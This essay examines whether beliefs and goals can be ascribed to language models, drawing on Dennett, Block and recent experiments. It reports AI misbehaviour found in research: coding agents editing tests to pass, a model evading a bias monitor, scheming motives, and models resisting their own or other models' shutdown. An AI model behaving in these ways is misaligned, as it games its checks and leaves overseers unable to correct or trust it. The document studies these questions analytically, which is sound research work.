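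- In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever furthers those desires in the light of those beliefs. A chess computer won't take your knight, for instance, because it knows that this would cost it a rook.

A programmer who took the design stance towards the coding agent would expect it to repair the faulty function. If the programmer took the intentional stance, and thought that the agent wanted to pass the test and that it knew it could edit the test file, they would expect it to edit the file.

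Dennett gives rules for attributing beliefs and desires to a system. We should credit it with believing the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available, and with basic desires, such as those for survival and comfort. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards when the system falls short. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a trick of the light or a lie from someone the believer trusts.

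Dennett's thesis is that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by ascribing beliefs and goals to it is a believer in the fullest sense. This threatens to count too many things as believers, since he also says that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe how interpretationists like Dennett avoid this problem. They require belief ascriptions to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, because describing its switch explains its behaviour just as well.

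### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett tried to explain what such predictions track. He printed six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots, using a program that drew five black bars and added random noise. Transmitting a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the dots that don't fit takes fewer. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it.

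Information theory tells us how much shorter the description can be. If noise flips each dot with probability p, the best method needs, on average, about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

plus a few to describe the bars.

| Dots flipped by noise | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 25% noise the bars are still worth mentioning, and someone who has spotted them can guess the colour of an unseen dot correctly three times out of four. At 50% the bars no longer help with guessing. One of Dennett's pictures has this much noise, and he denies that it contains the bars, although the same program drew it. By the same reasoning, a history of rewards for cheating would not show that an agent wants to cheat if nothing in its behaviour, in any situation, supported that conclusion.

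Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. An Earthling who overhears a woman on the phone learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it. The Martian has to track every particle to reach the same conclusion, and has no idea how the Earthling did it. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's conclusion that such patterns hold despite physical variations that might as well be random. For example, the car would still arrive if the husband took a different road.

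### Is this instrumentalism after all?

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, whereas Dennett wanted the patterns in people's actions to be real. Fred Dretske replied that centres of gravity are real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett answers with the example of his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. We take centres of gravity seriously because they help us represent real forces.

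Dennett calls his position mild realism. It falls between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs must be structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett differs from a plain instrumentalist because he thinks that observers discover these patterns and can be wrong about them. For example, believing in astrology doesn't make people's lives predictable from their birth dates.

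Critics doubt that this is enough. *Instrumentalism 2*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, still classifies Dennett as an instrumentalist and gives an argument that the pattern in a person's behaviour need not have any counterpart in the brain. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far his account is committed to realism and proposes a stricter criterion, under which a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's states into it. This criterion resembles the limits realists place on alignment maps in the interchange test. Wallace (2024), who applies Dennett's idea to physics, thinks real patterns are only part of the answer to what exists at different scales.

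Interpretationism also has difficulty with causation. If wanting the tests to pass is a pattern in what the agent does, it seems odd to say that the want caused the edit, because the edit is part of the pattern. An interpretationist can reply that the explanation still predicts what happens when we intervene. If we tell the agent that a person will grade its work and ignore the tests, its editing, its choice of what to check and its final report should all change together. But this intervention changes the agent's information, and we still only infer the want.

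### From people to language models

Smolin and Wilder, whose experiment is described below, quote Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's (2025) formulation of interpretationism, according to which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasise that interpretationism does not make belief depend on consciousness or on any particular internal state. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) similarly treats truthfulness, and even coherent beliefs and intentions, as consistent patterns of behaviour.

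Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the view to a simulated town whose inhabitants were language models with added memory and planning. One had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every other resident, invited them all and asked what activities they would like. Little besides this goal connects these conversations, so an interpretationist would say the agent wanted to hold a party.

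The case is unusually easy because the programmers had written the goal into the agent's description. With an ordinary chatbot, we have to infer both what it believes and what it wants. "Sufficiently well" is also vague. It doesn't specify how accurate the predictions must be, and a story that predicts well in one kind of conversation may fail in another.

Representationalists think that having a belief requires an internal state representing what is believed. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. Behavioural evidence is still needed, because a pattern of activations counts as a belief only if it plays the role of one, and *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that the tools of mechanistic interpretability can't establish this on their own.

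Some of the dispute is about words. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that language models have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that a quasi-belief is exactly what an interpretationist means by a belief, but that Chalmers is defining a new term rather than offering a theory of belief. People can then discuss whether Claude quasi-believes that animal welfare is important without first agreeing on what a mind is. The new term doesn't make predictions based on quasi-beliefs any more accurate, though, so someone still has to test them.

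### The giant lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine, which became known as Blockhead, would converse as well as a person by looking up its replies, but it seems absurd to say that it believes anything. If this objection is right, whether a system has beliefs depends on what happens inside it as well as on what it does.

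A common reply is that nobody could build the table. If each of 20 turns in a conversation could be any of 1,000 remarks, the table would need

1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰

entries, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any machine small enough to exist must produce its replies in some more economical way, so good conversation is strong evidence that a system isn't Blockhead. This is a sound reply to anyone who worries that a real chatbot might be a lookup table. It doesn't answer Block's question about what belief is, because an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition.

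Dennett's compression test does not exclude Blockhead either. The machine's replies would follow the same pattern as a person's, and "it believes that Paris is in France" would summarise millions of entries. An interpretationist can accept that Blockhead has beliefs, strange as that sounds, or adopt what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call supplemented interpretationism, on which predictable behaviour is enough for belief only if some further condition holds, such as not being a lookup table. That condition gives the intuitive answer that Blockhead has no beliefs, but an interpretationist who adds it concedes that behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a system has beliefs.

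The table also matters for prediction. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge list of unknown origin and passes 120 tests. If 1% of the entries were wrong, it would still pass 120 random tests about 30% of the time, and the tests would not reveal where the errors were. We trust a calculator because we have a simple theory of how it multiplies, which the tests confirm. Worden thinks neural networks are like the list, because any theory of one would have to include billions of separate weights. That doesn't follow, because a theory of a network's behaviour can be much shorter than a list of its weights, and researchers can test it on cases they did not use to build it.

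### One hidden number and sixteen questions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, carried out such a test in September 2026. They asked whether a single number, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- Kidney disease: does this patient have it? The profiles came from a national health survey in the United States.
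- Werewolf: is this player a werewolf? In this game, most players try to identify hidden werewolves, who try to eliminate them. The transcripts came from games between language models.
- Social science: would the average outcome of a survey experiment be higher in condition A than in condition B?

For every case, they put 16 questions to each of nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Three questions required an estimate of how likely the event was, given as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

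One of these decisions came without further guidance. The remaining 12 consisted of four decision problems, each presented in three ways. A question might tell the model to screen anyone whose chance of having the disease is at least 10%. It might say instead that missing a case is nine times as costly as an unnecessary screening, or offer a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not. These are equivalent for anyone who maximises the expected result. If the probability is p, a bet that gains r points or loses 1 is worth taking when

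pr − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/(r + 1)

With r = 9, the threshold is 10%. The other thresholds were 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder treated the degree of belief in each case as a latent variable z, between 0 and 1, that nobody observes directly but that affects the answers. Once z is fixed, the answers are independent of each other, so any correlation between them must be due to z.

This would mean little without limits on how z affects the answers. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions can come out in 2¹³ = 8,192 ways, and someone could simply assign a different value of z to each. The number would then encode the answers perfectly, even if they were random, and nobody would call it a belief. Smolin and Wilder therefore required that a higher z always make one particular answer more likely. For question j, their main model is

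logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The value of αⱼ shifts the point at which the model changes its mind, and βⱼ determines how sharply it does so. When a question asked for a numerical probability, the answers had to average z, which ties the hidden number to the ordinary scale of probability.

An example shows what βⱼ does. Suppose that the model changes its mind at exactly 10%.

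| Degree of belief | Chance of screening if β = 3 | Chance of screening if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 60% |
| 5% | 10% | 41% |

With a β of 3, the model's belief nearly determines its choice. With a β of 0.5, the choice is still related to the belief, but an observer who knew the belief would often predict the wrong choice.

### What the number predicted

Smolin and Wilder estimated these settings on one group of cases and tested them on another. For each test case, they inferred z from the likelihood questions and used it to predict all 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

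They scored the predictions using the concordance index and R². The concordance index measures how often the predictions correctly order two cases in which the model gave different answers, so guessing would score 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. The most capable models had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95 and an R² of about 60% to 90%. Weaker models did much worse, and the scores broadly rose with general ability.

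One hidden number, z, was apparently enough to explain the answers. Adding a second, or letting z affect the answers through a more flexible curve, made no detectable difference. If the models had been drawing on several unrelated dispositions, a more complicated explanation would have done better.

The predictions also transferred. In one test, Smolin and Wilder left out all the questions with one kind of wording, such as bets, and predicted them from what they had learned about the other two. In another, they left out a whole domain. They could do this because the instructed threshold τ was part of the formula,

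logit Pr(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

with the same α and β for every wording. For the best models, concordance was still close to 1 and R² was about 0.6 to 0.8, even when both the wording and the domain were new. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy. This is the strongest evidence in the study for the interpretationist, because a habit of answering one kind of question in one way would not be expected to transfer like this.

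A capable model's own estimate was also a good measure of its belief. Asking once for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers combined. Weaker models gave less informative estimates, and their decisions depended on the wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may still have degrees of belief but do not hold them as probabilities.

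### How far the result goes

All the unknowns had yes-or-no answers, and each question required a single decision. A coding agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row, many about what to find out next, and one number could not describe everything it believes about a project.

The study also provides much more evidence about beliefs than about desires. In most of the decisions, the instructions supplied the goal by stating a threshold, a cost or a payoff. Following the stated payoffs consistently is difficult, and the weaker models often failed to do it. But someone who wants to explain why an agent edited a test file usually doesn't know the agent's goal, and the study doesn't show how to find it.

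The result also doesn't answer Block's objection, because a lookup table filled with GPT-5.6 Terra's answers would score exactly as well as the model itself. An ordinary medical risk calculator might too, if someone programmed it to compare its risk estimate with each threshold. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything. Every prompt also told the model to reason before answering, so a capable model may have written down a probability each time and compared it with the threshold. In that case, the coherence belongs partly to the text it wrote.

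The reasoning a model writes before answering can change its belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning.

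The question "what does the model believe?" can be incomplete, because two copies of a model may start with similar views about a patient and end with different ones. This fits Chalmers's view that the thing we talk to is a thread of conversation and its memory, not the model as a whole. But evidence from a different piece of reasoning usually still had some predictive value, so the copies have something in common.

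### Why deception is harder

Explaining a model's behaviour by its beliefs and goals is especially important for detecting deception. The Google DeepMind paper *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and either label requires a claim about what the model believes and wants.

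Smith and colleagues take an interpretationist approach, which they consider often useful. A programmer who says "Gemini thinks I'm using a different tool" usually knows what to add to the prompt. They argue that the approach depends on a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing any two helps us infer the third. We can usually assume that animals' desires include food, safety and mates. With language models, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, and many combinations of the two can fit the same action.

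An apparently deceptive action may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be trying to mislead its owner, or it could have learned that whining opens doors. To tell the difference, Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. They describe a similar case in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. We can't tell from the summaries alone whether it planned to hide its bias or acquired a habit of phrasing with no plan behind it.

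Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model means to deceive. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent who must tell the President whether documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. An actor who delivers a false line isn't lying to the audience, and the model may likewise not have been trying to deceive anyone. But the question itself could have made the model suspicious, so its answer doesn't prove that it saw the scene as fiction when it gave the assurance.

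A prompt can also appear to change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, they found it very hard to get the model to admit otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, and models almost always dropped the MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then "I am Qwen" was false but honest. A researcher who assumed the belief had stayed the same would have labelled the statement a lie.

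These findings don't contradict Smolin and Wilder's, because the two papers cover different conditions. Smolin and Wilder changed the wording of a decision but did not ask models to play deceptive characters. In Werewolf, they used only the viewpoints of non-werewolf players, so no model's role required it to hide what it thought. Asking for a probability worked well under these conditions. Smith and colleagues point out that asking is least reliable when a model is keeping up a lie, which is when a detector is most needed.

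Goals can be as changeable as beliefs. The Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* applied a model of polite human speech to chatbots. By default, the chatbots often put being informative ahead of being kind, but a prompt could easily make them highly sycophantic. One response to this changeability is to ascribe goals to a character the language model plays, as Anthropic's *The persona selection model* does.

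Smith and colleagues think that agents that act on the world may be easier to interpret than chatbots. When a chatbot contradicts itself, there is no obvious reason to treat either statement as its real opinion. If a coding agent reports that it fixed a function but has edited only the test file, its actions count against its report. The edit could still have several possible motives.

### Is it a mistake to ascribe mental states at all?

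Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meanings only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a chatbot's "the tests pass" would have no literal meaning, even though readers understand it. The 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, quoted in ACM Queue, had already warned that people tend to "impute meaning where there is none".

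Lederman and Mahowald consider a milder position, on which a language model is like a library. The model's text has meaning, but only because people wrote the text it learned from. They defend this position for much of what models write, including new sentences. It is harder to defend when a model invents a name for something new, since no earlier writer used the name that way. Interpretationists have a simple explanation, which is that the model intended the name to refer to that thing.

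The disagreement depends on what an intention is. If it is a pattern that makes behaviour predictable, then Smolin and Wilder's kind of evidence is relevant, and it would be premature to say that models cannot have intentions. If it requires something more, such as consciousness or a particular causal history, no amount of successful prediction will show that a model has one. The warning about readers is reasonable on either view, because people easily find intentions in text, and the fact that a psychological story sounds right is therefore hardly evidence for it.

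Explanations in terms of beliefs and goals can stop being useful. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (Browning and Theunissen, 2026) compares language models with the unfamiliar cultures that social scientists study. In both cases, observers have to decide whether strange behaviour makes sense from some other point of view or is irrational. The paper recommends the pragmatic and pluralist methods that social scientists developed for this problem, and accepts that some behaviour is better explained in non-rational terms.

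A language model may miscount the letters in a word that it can define correctly. The model receives text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so its input doesn't directly show the spelling. This explanation is simpler than inventing a strange belief about spelling to account for the error. It is an explanation from the design stance, which Dennett would also recommend when treating the system as rational no longer works.

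It isn't always obvious when to stop explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals, because adding a desire can make almost any behaviour look rational. Smolin and Wilder note that a model that demands better odds for a bet than for an equivalent decision could be averse to risk. That is plausible if the same aversion predicts its other choices. If each new question requires a new preference, the explanation would eventually be as long as a list of the model's answers.

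## Rival stories that fit the same behaviour

Underdetermination occurs when several incompatible stories fit all the available evidence. It does little harm while conditions stay the same, because the stories make the same predictions. It matters under distribution shift, when people use a system in conditions unlike those in which developers trained or tested it.

The four views start to lead to different advice here. A realist who takes a story's past success as a sign that it is true can expect it to keep working in new conditions, but an instrumentalist needs some other reason to rely on it there.

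### Three motives, one behaviour in training

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a case in which the rival stories are about motives. It uses "cognitive pattern" to mean any computation inside an AI that influences what the AI does. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to well-rewarded actions, so the behavioural selection model predicts that an AI will tend to end up with patterns that cause their own selection.

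The model is a causal graph. For a coding agent, it looks roughly like this:

actions → tests passed and rating → reward → influence after training → long-term power

Another AI model gives the rating, and the reward is the number of tests passed plus that rating. A pattern has "influence after training" if it still affects what the agent does once people are using the agent. A motive is a pattern that favours actions likely to bring about some outcome, which can be anywhere on the graph. To see how strongly training selects a motive, we work out which actions the motive would lead to and how much those actions would increase its influence.

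Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 training tasks have a faulty test that rejects correct code. An agent that only wants to write what the programmer asked for will pass 90. An agent that will do anything to pass could pass all 100, so training favours its motive over the intended one. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could earn the full reward:

- A fitness-seeker wants influence after training for its own sake, or wants something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
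- A schemer wants something that influence would help it achieve, and seeks reward and influence as a means to long-term power.
- A kludge is a patchwork of smaller aims and habits, such as passing tests and pleasing the rater, that together earn the full reward.

If several motives all lead to the best-rewarded actions, we can't tell them apart even with a complete record of training. They could lead to very different behaviour later.

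| Motive | If developers offer a reward for bad behaviour | Once people are using the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward for its own sake | Takes the reward | Probably keeps doing whatever its conditions reward |
| Scheming | Probably behaves well, to avoid retraining | Tries to gain long-term power |
| Kludge | Depends on its habits | Depends on its habits, and may act much as it did in training |

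Researchers sometimes call such an offer an "honest test" because the developers actually give the agent the reward. An agent that seeks reward will accept even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove that motive. But an agent that refuses could be a schemer, a fitness-seeker that cares more about influence than reward, or well behaved.

The kludge story is the hardest to refute because, as Mallen and Shlegeris point out, one can describe any behaviour as a collection of motives, each for a different situation. Nobody can use this story to predict what an agent will do without first specifying which motives the agent has.

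Other considerations favour different motives. A network may need fewer parameters to store one general motive than many small ones, which counts against kludges. But habits are quicker to apply than plans, which counts in favour of habits. Schemers might be more likely because many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, although one commenter objected that counting goals this way is invalid without evidence about what networks tend to learn. Pre-training still shapes much of what current models do, and many of them finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the best-rewarded cheats, so perhaps none of the three motives describes them exactly.

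Mallen has since said that the model leaves out some important influences, above all reflection. An AI that thinks about its motives might change them, and he says this could turn out to be the main source of AI motives. He also expects that AI systems, once they are stable enough over long periods, will shape one another's motives, as people do through culture. The original post also mentions path dependence. For example, if developers catch an agent cheating early in training, it may never try that cheat again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward.

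He still calls the model quite predictive, especially in the short to medium term. The general argument is that powerful AIs are good at making things happen, so we should expect the patterns that survive training to be those that cause their own selection. He also compares AI motives with human ones. Evolution favoured both the desire for status and curiosity, but knowing which is stronger in someone helps us predict whether they will pursue prestigious titles or become a researcher.

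This is a good reason to care about motives when predicting behaviour in new conditions, but it doesn't show which motive a particular agent has. If the agent is a schemer, we can't take reassurance from the thousands of training tasks on which it behaved like the others.

### How much behaviour reveals about beliefs

The behavioural selection model often assumes that a capable AI has roughly accurate beliefs, and asks what it wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, mostly consider the opposite case, in which an observer knows what an agent wants but not how it thinks the world works. They make four main assumptions:

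- The agent acts as if it had a world model, which is a causal model of its surroundings. Its network need not contain anything that resembles one.
- The agent is "grounded", which means that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.
- The agent chooses whatever it expects to give the best result.
- The observer has data on every available decision and can see how good each result was by the agent's own standard.

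Even with these generous assumptions, an observer may be unable to predict the agent's choices in other settings. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure is at level 0 for 60% of patients and level 1 for the other 40%. Patients then start taking a second drug that puts everyone at level 1. Two world models fit the original data perfectly but predict different effects from the drug.

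| | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, under both world models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under one world model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the other | 80% | 40% |

The agent will choose B if it has the world model in the middle row and A if it has the one in the bottom row. Its behaviour so far doesn't show which model it has.

The data do set some limits. Among the patients who were already at level 1, B worked for everyone and A worked for half. The second drug leaves their blood pressure where it was, so B will work for at least 40% of all patients and A for at least 20%. Nobody knows how either treatment will affect the other 60% once their blood pressure changes. B could therefore work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of patients, and A for between 20% and 80%. The advantage of B over A is somewhere between

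40% − 80% = −40 points and 100% − 20% = +80 points.

The range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative would be better under every world model that fits the data, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. The medical AI is therefore neither weakly nor strongly predictable.

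It would be more predictable if the new condition had been common in the original data. Let q be the share of patients who were already at level 1, and keep the success rates for those patients the same. The advantage of B is then at least

q − (0.5q + 1 − q) = 1.5q − 1

which is positive if q is more than two-thirds. In that case, the observer could be certain that the agent would not choose A. Past behaviour can thus justify a prediction about new conditions, but how far it does so depends on how much of the data came from similar conditions. Data from several different environments can narrow the range further.

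Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing, whatever the data are. They also prove that behaviour cannot show whether an agent intends to be fair, meaning that it expects the same result for a person whatever group they belong to. Any behaviour is compatible with expecting the same result and also with expecting a large difference.

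Relaxing the assumptions widens the range of possible values for B's advantage. In the example, the lower limit falls from −40 to about −55 points if the agent's beliefs about the original environment can be slightly wrong. The limit is −64 if the agent cares about its own measure of health, which agrees with the observed measure at least 90% of the time when the patient is well. If the two measures have no known connection, the limit is −100 and any value is possible. This last case resembles the problem of the three motives, since a fitness-seeker and a schemer can earn the same rewards while wanting quite different things.

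### When reliance on a pattern breaks it

Using a prediction can itself cause a distribution shift. The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism in 1976 of the statistical models that governments used to choose policies. In earlier decades, lower unemployment had tended to go with higher inflation, and it seemed that a government could have less of one by accepting more of the other. A simple version of the relation is

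inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (6% − unemployment)

Suppose people have expected 2% inflation for years, and that inflation is 2% when unemployment is 6%, and 3% when unemployment is 4%. A government that aims for 4% unemployment may expect 3% inflation. But once people expect 3%, inflation rises to 4%, and when they expect 4%, it rises to 5%. The original pattern predicted well only because expectations were steady, and the policy changed them. In the 1970s, several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

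Lucas wanted economists to base their predictions on things that a policy change would not alter, such as people's preferences. A story about an AI's motives is an attempt to find something similarly stable.

Developers can cause the same problem when they use a test to decide which models to release. At first, a good score may be a sign of good behaviour elsewhere. If they keep changing the training until the model passes, they may teach it to behave well only in tests, or to recognise tests more easily. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The warning from economics applies here too, because the score's past success came before anyone was selecting models for it. The comparison isn't exact, since people revise their expectations by themselves, while a model's weights usually change only when developers retrain it.

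### How an experiment separates rivals

The two stories about the coding agent are that it wants the tests to pass and that it only has a habit of editing test files. Suppose the habit covers just one common type of file. Both stories predict that the agent will edit the tests in 90% of the training tasks where its honest fixes fail. If it does so in 900 out of 1,000 such tasks, the result is equally likely under both stories, so it favours neither.

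A researcher then gives the agent a project whose tests are in an unfamiliar format. The goal story still predicts edits in 90% of trials, but the habit story predicts only 20%. The agent edits the tests in 8 out of 10 trials. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this result under the goal story divided by its probability under the habit story:

(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.2⁸ × 0.8²) ≈ 2,600

The ten trials in the new conditions favour the goal story by about 2,600 to 1, whereas a thousand trials in the old conditions could not distinguish the two stories. Even someone who had thought the habit story 100 times as likely should now think the goal story about 26 times as likely.

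However, the ratio compares only these two stories. A third story that predicted edits in 80% of trials would fit the result about 1.6 times as well as the goal story. The calculation also assumes the trials are independent, and ten runs on one project are weaker evidence about other projects than one run on each of ten projects.

Supporters of each story also have to state its predictions before the experiment. If a supporter of the habit story can decide afterwards that the new format looked familiar, and so raise the prediction from 20% to 80%, the experiment can no longer distinguish between the rival stories. Most stories about real AI systems don't include numbers, which makes their predictions easy to revise in this way.

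### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown. Some models, particularly OpenAI's o3, often prevented the shutdown, even when told to allow it. The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* quotes Palisade's suggestion that models may have a "preference against being shut down or replaced", which they could have acquired by learning that survival is useful for their goals. It also reports that the models often gave a different reason, saying they were trying to complete their tasks.

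In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested the rival stories. They ran each version of the test about 1,000 times and found that the model seemed confused about its priorities.

| What the researchers told Gemini or changed | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
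| An advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| A clear statement that allowing shutdown came before everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, and a warning that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after it had finished the problems | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but the researchers counted any action except asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including looking around first or trying to submit answers early. The other 93% of runs were therefore not necessarily sabotage. In 89% of the failures that followed an advance instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

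o3 and o4-mini also complied fully when given the clear statement, over 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that these tests give little evidence of a survival drive, but did not rule out a mild preference for survival. They also accepted that resistance might reappear in other conditions or in more runs. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%.

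Palisade had less success with its own clearer instructions. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter wording mostly reduced resistance, but in Grok 4 it rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade thought that survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions "can't be the whole explanation". Rajamanoharan and Nanda found in their own tests that Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs, so the exact wording probably explains some of the disagreement. They did not test Grok 4, whose result remains unexplained.

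Critics replied in the comments that the results also fit instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals might all resist shutdown because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. An agent might reason this way and still give more weight to a clear order. One of the researchers answered that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task is importantly different from having a general drive to survive, because a suitable instruction may be enough to prevent the former.

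| Story | Clear order to allow shutdown | Shutdown after the task |
|---|---|---|
| A strong drive to survive | Resists | Resists |
| Survival as a means of finishing the task | Complies if the order outweighs the task | Complies |
| Confusion about which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies |

The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a strong drive to survive in the models tested, but they barely distinguish the other two stories. One commenter suggested training a goal into a model instead of stating it in the instructions, which might produce resistance without conflicting instructions. Another pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which most models tried to prevent their replacement even without an explicit goal. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

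Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to measure self-preservation without setting a task against a shutdown. They asked each model whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better on standard tests. The model saw the same scores twice, answering once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model chose to keep the current system when playing that system, but recommended replacing it when playing the replacement.

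The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, and was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. A model that chose at random each time would score 25%, but it would also make the opposite reversal just as often, which the real models rarely did. An instruction to accept replacement reduced the rate from 76.6% to 32.1% in one Qwen model, and from 33.2% to 3.2% in a related model trained to reason.

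The cause of the pattern is uncertain. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that the rate measures preferences under test conditions, not the motives behind them. A model might favour whichever system the prompt tells it to be, as a barrister argues for a client, without caring about its own survival. A low rate is also ambiguous. In a separate test with real scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores, so it may just defer to challengers. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) likewise treats a choice to keep running as a preference within a test, not as proof of a self-preservation motive.

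Models may also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash stopped another model from being shut down in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of positive interactions. A Google DeepMind team had found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goals. Dawn Song, one of the new study's researchers, told Fortune that its prompts contained no such language. The findings are compatible because they concern different behaviour. A model gains no running time by protecting another, so a drive for its own survival does not obviously explain the result.

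### What each view can say about these cases

A realist thinks there is a fact about why Gemini failed to comply, even if our evidence can't show what it is. But the no-miracles argument gives little support to any one explanation when its rivals have been equally successful, so a realist shouldn't expect a motive inferred from training to hold in deployment just because it fitted the training data. Evidence from inside the network could help, although even small networks can have thousands of circuits that pass the same test.

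Outside training, an instrumentalist has no more reason to rely on "the agent seeks reward" than on the rival stories. Bellot and colleagues' bounds are useful to an instrumentalist because they show which predictions hold under every world model that fits the data. Where the stories predict different behaviour, the instrumentalist has to run new tests, prepare for more than one outcome or inspect the underlying mechanism, as Hausman recommends.

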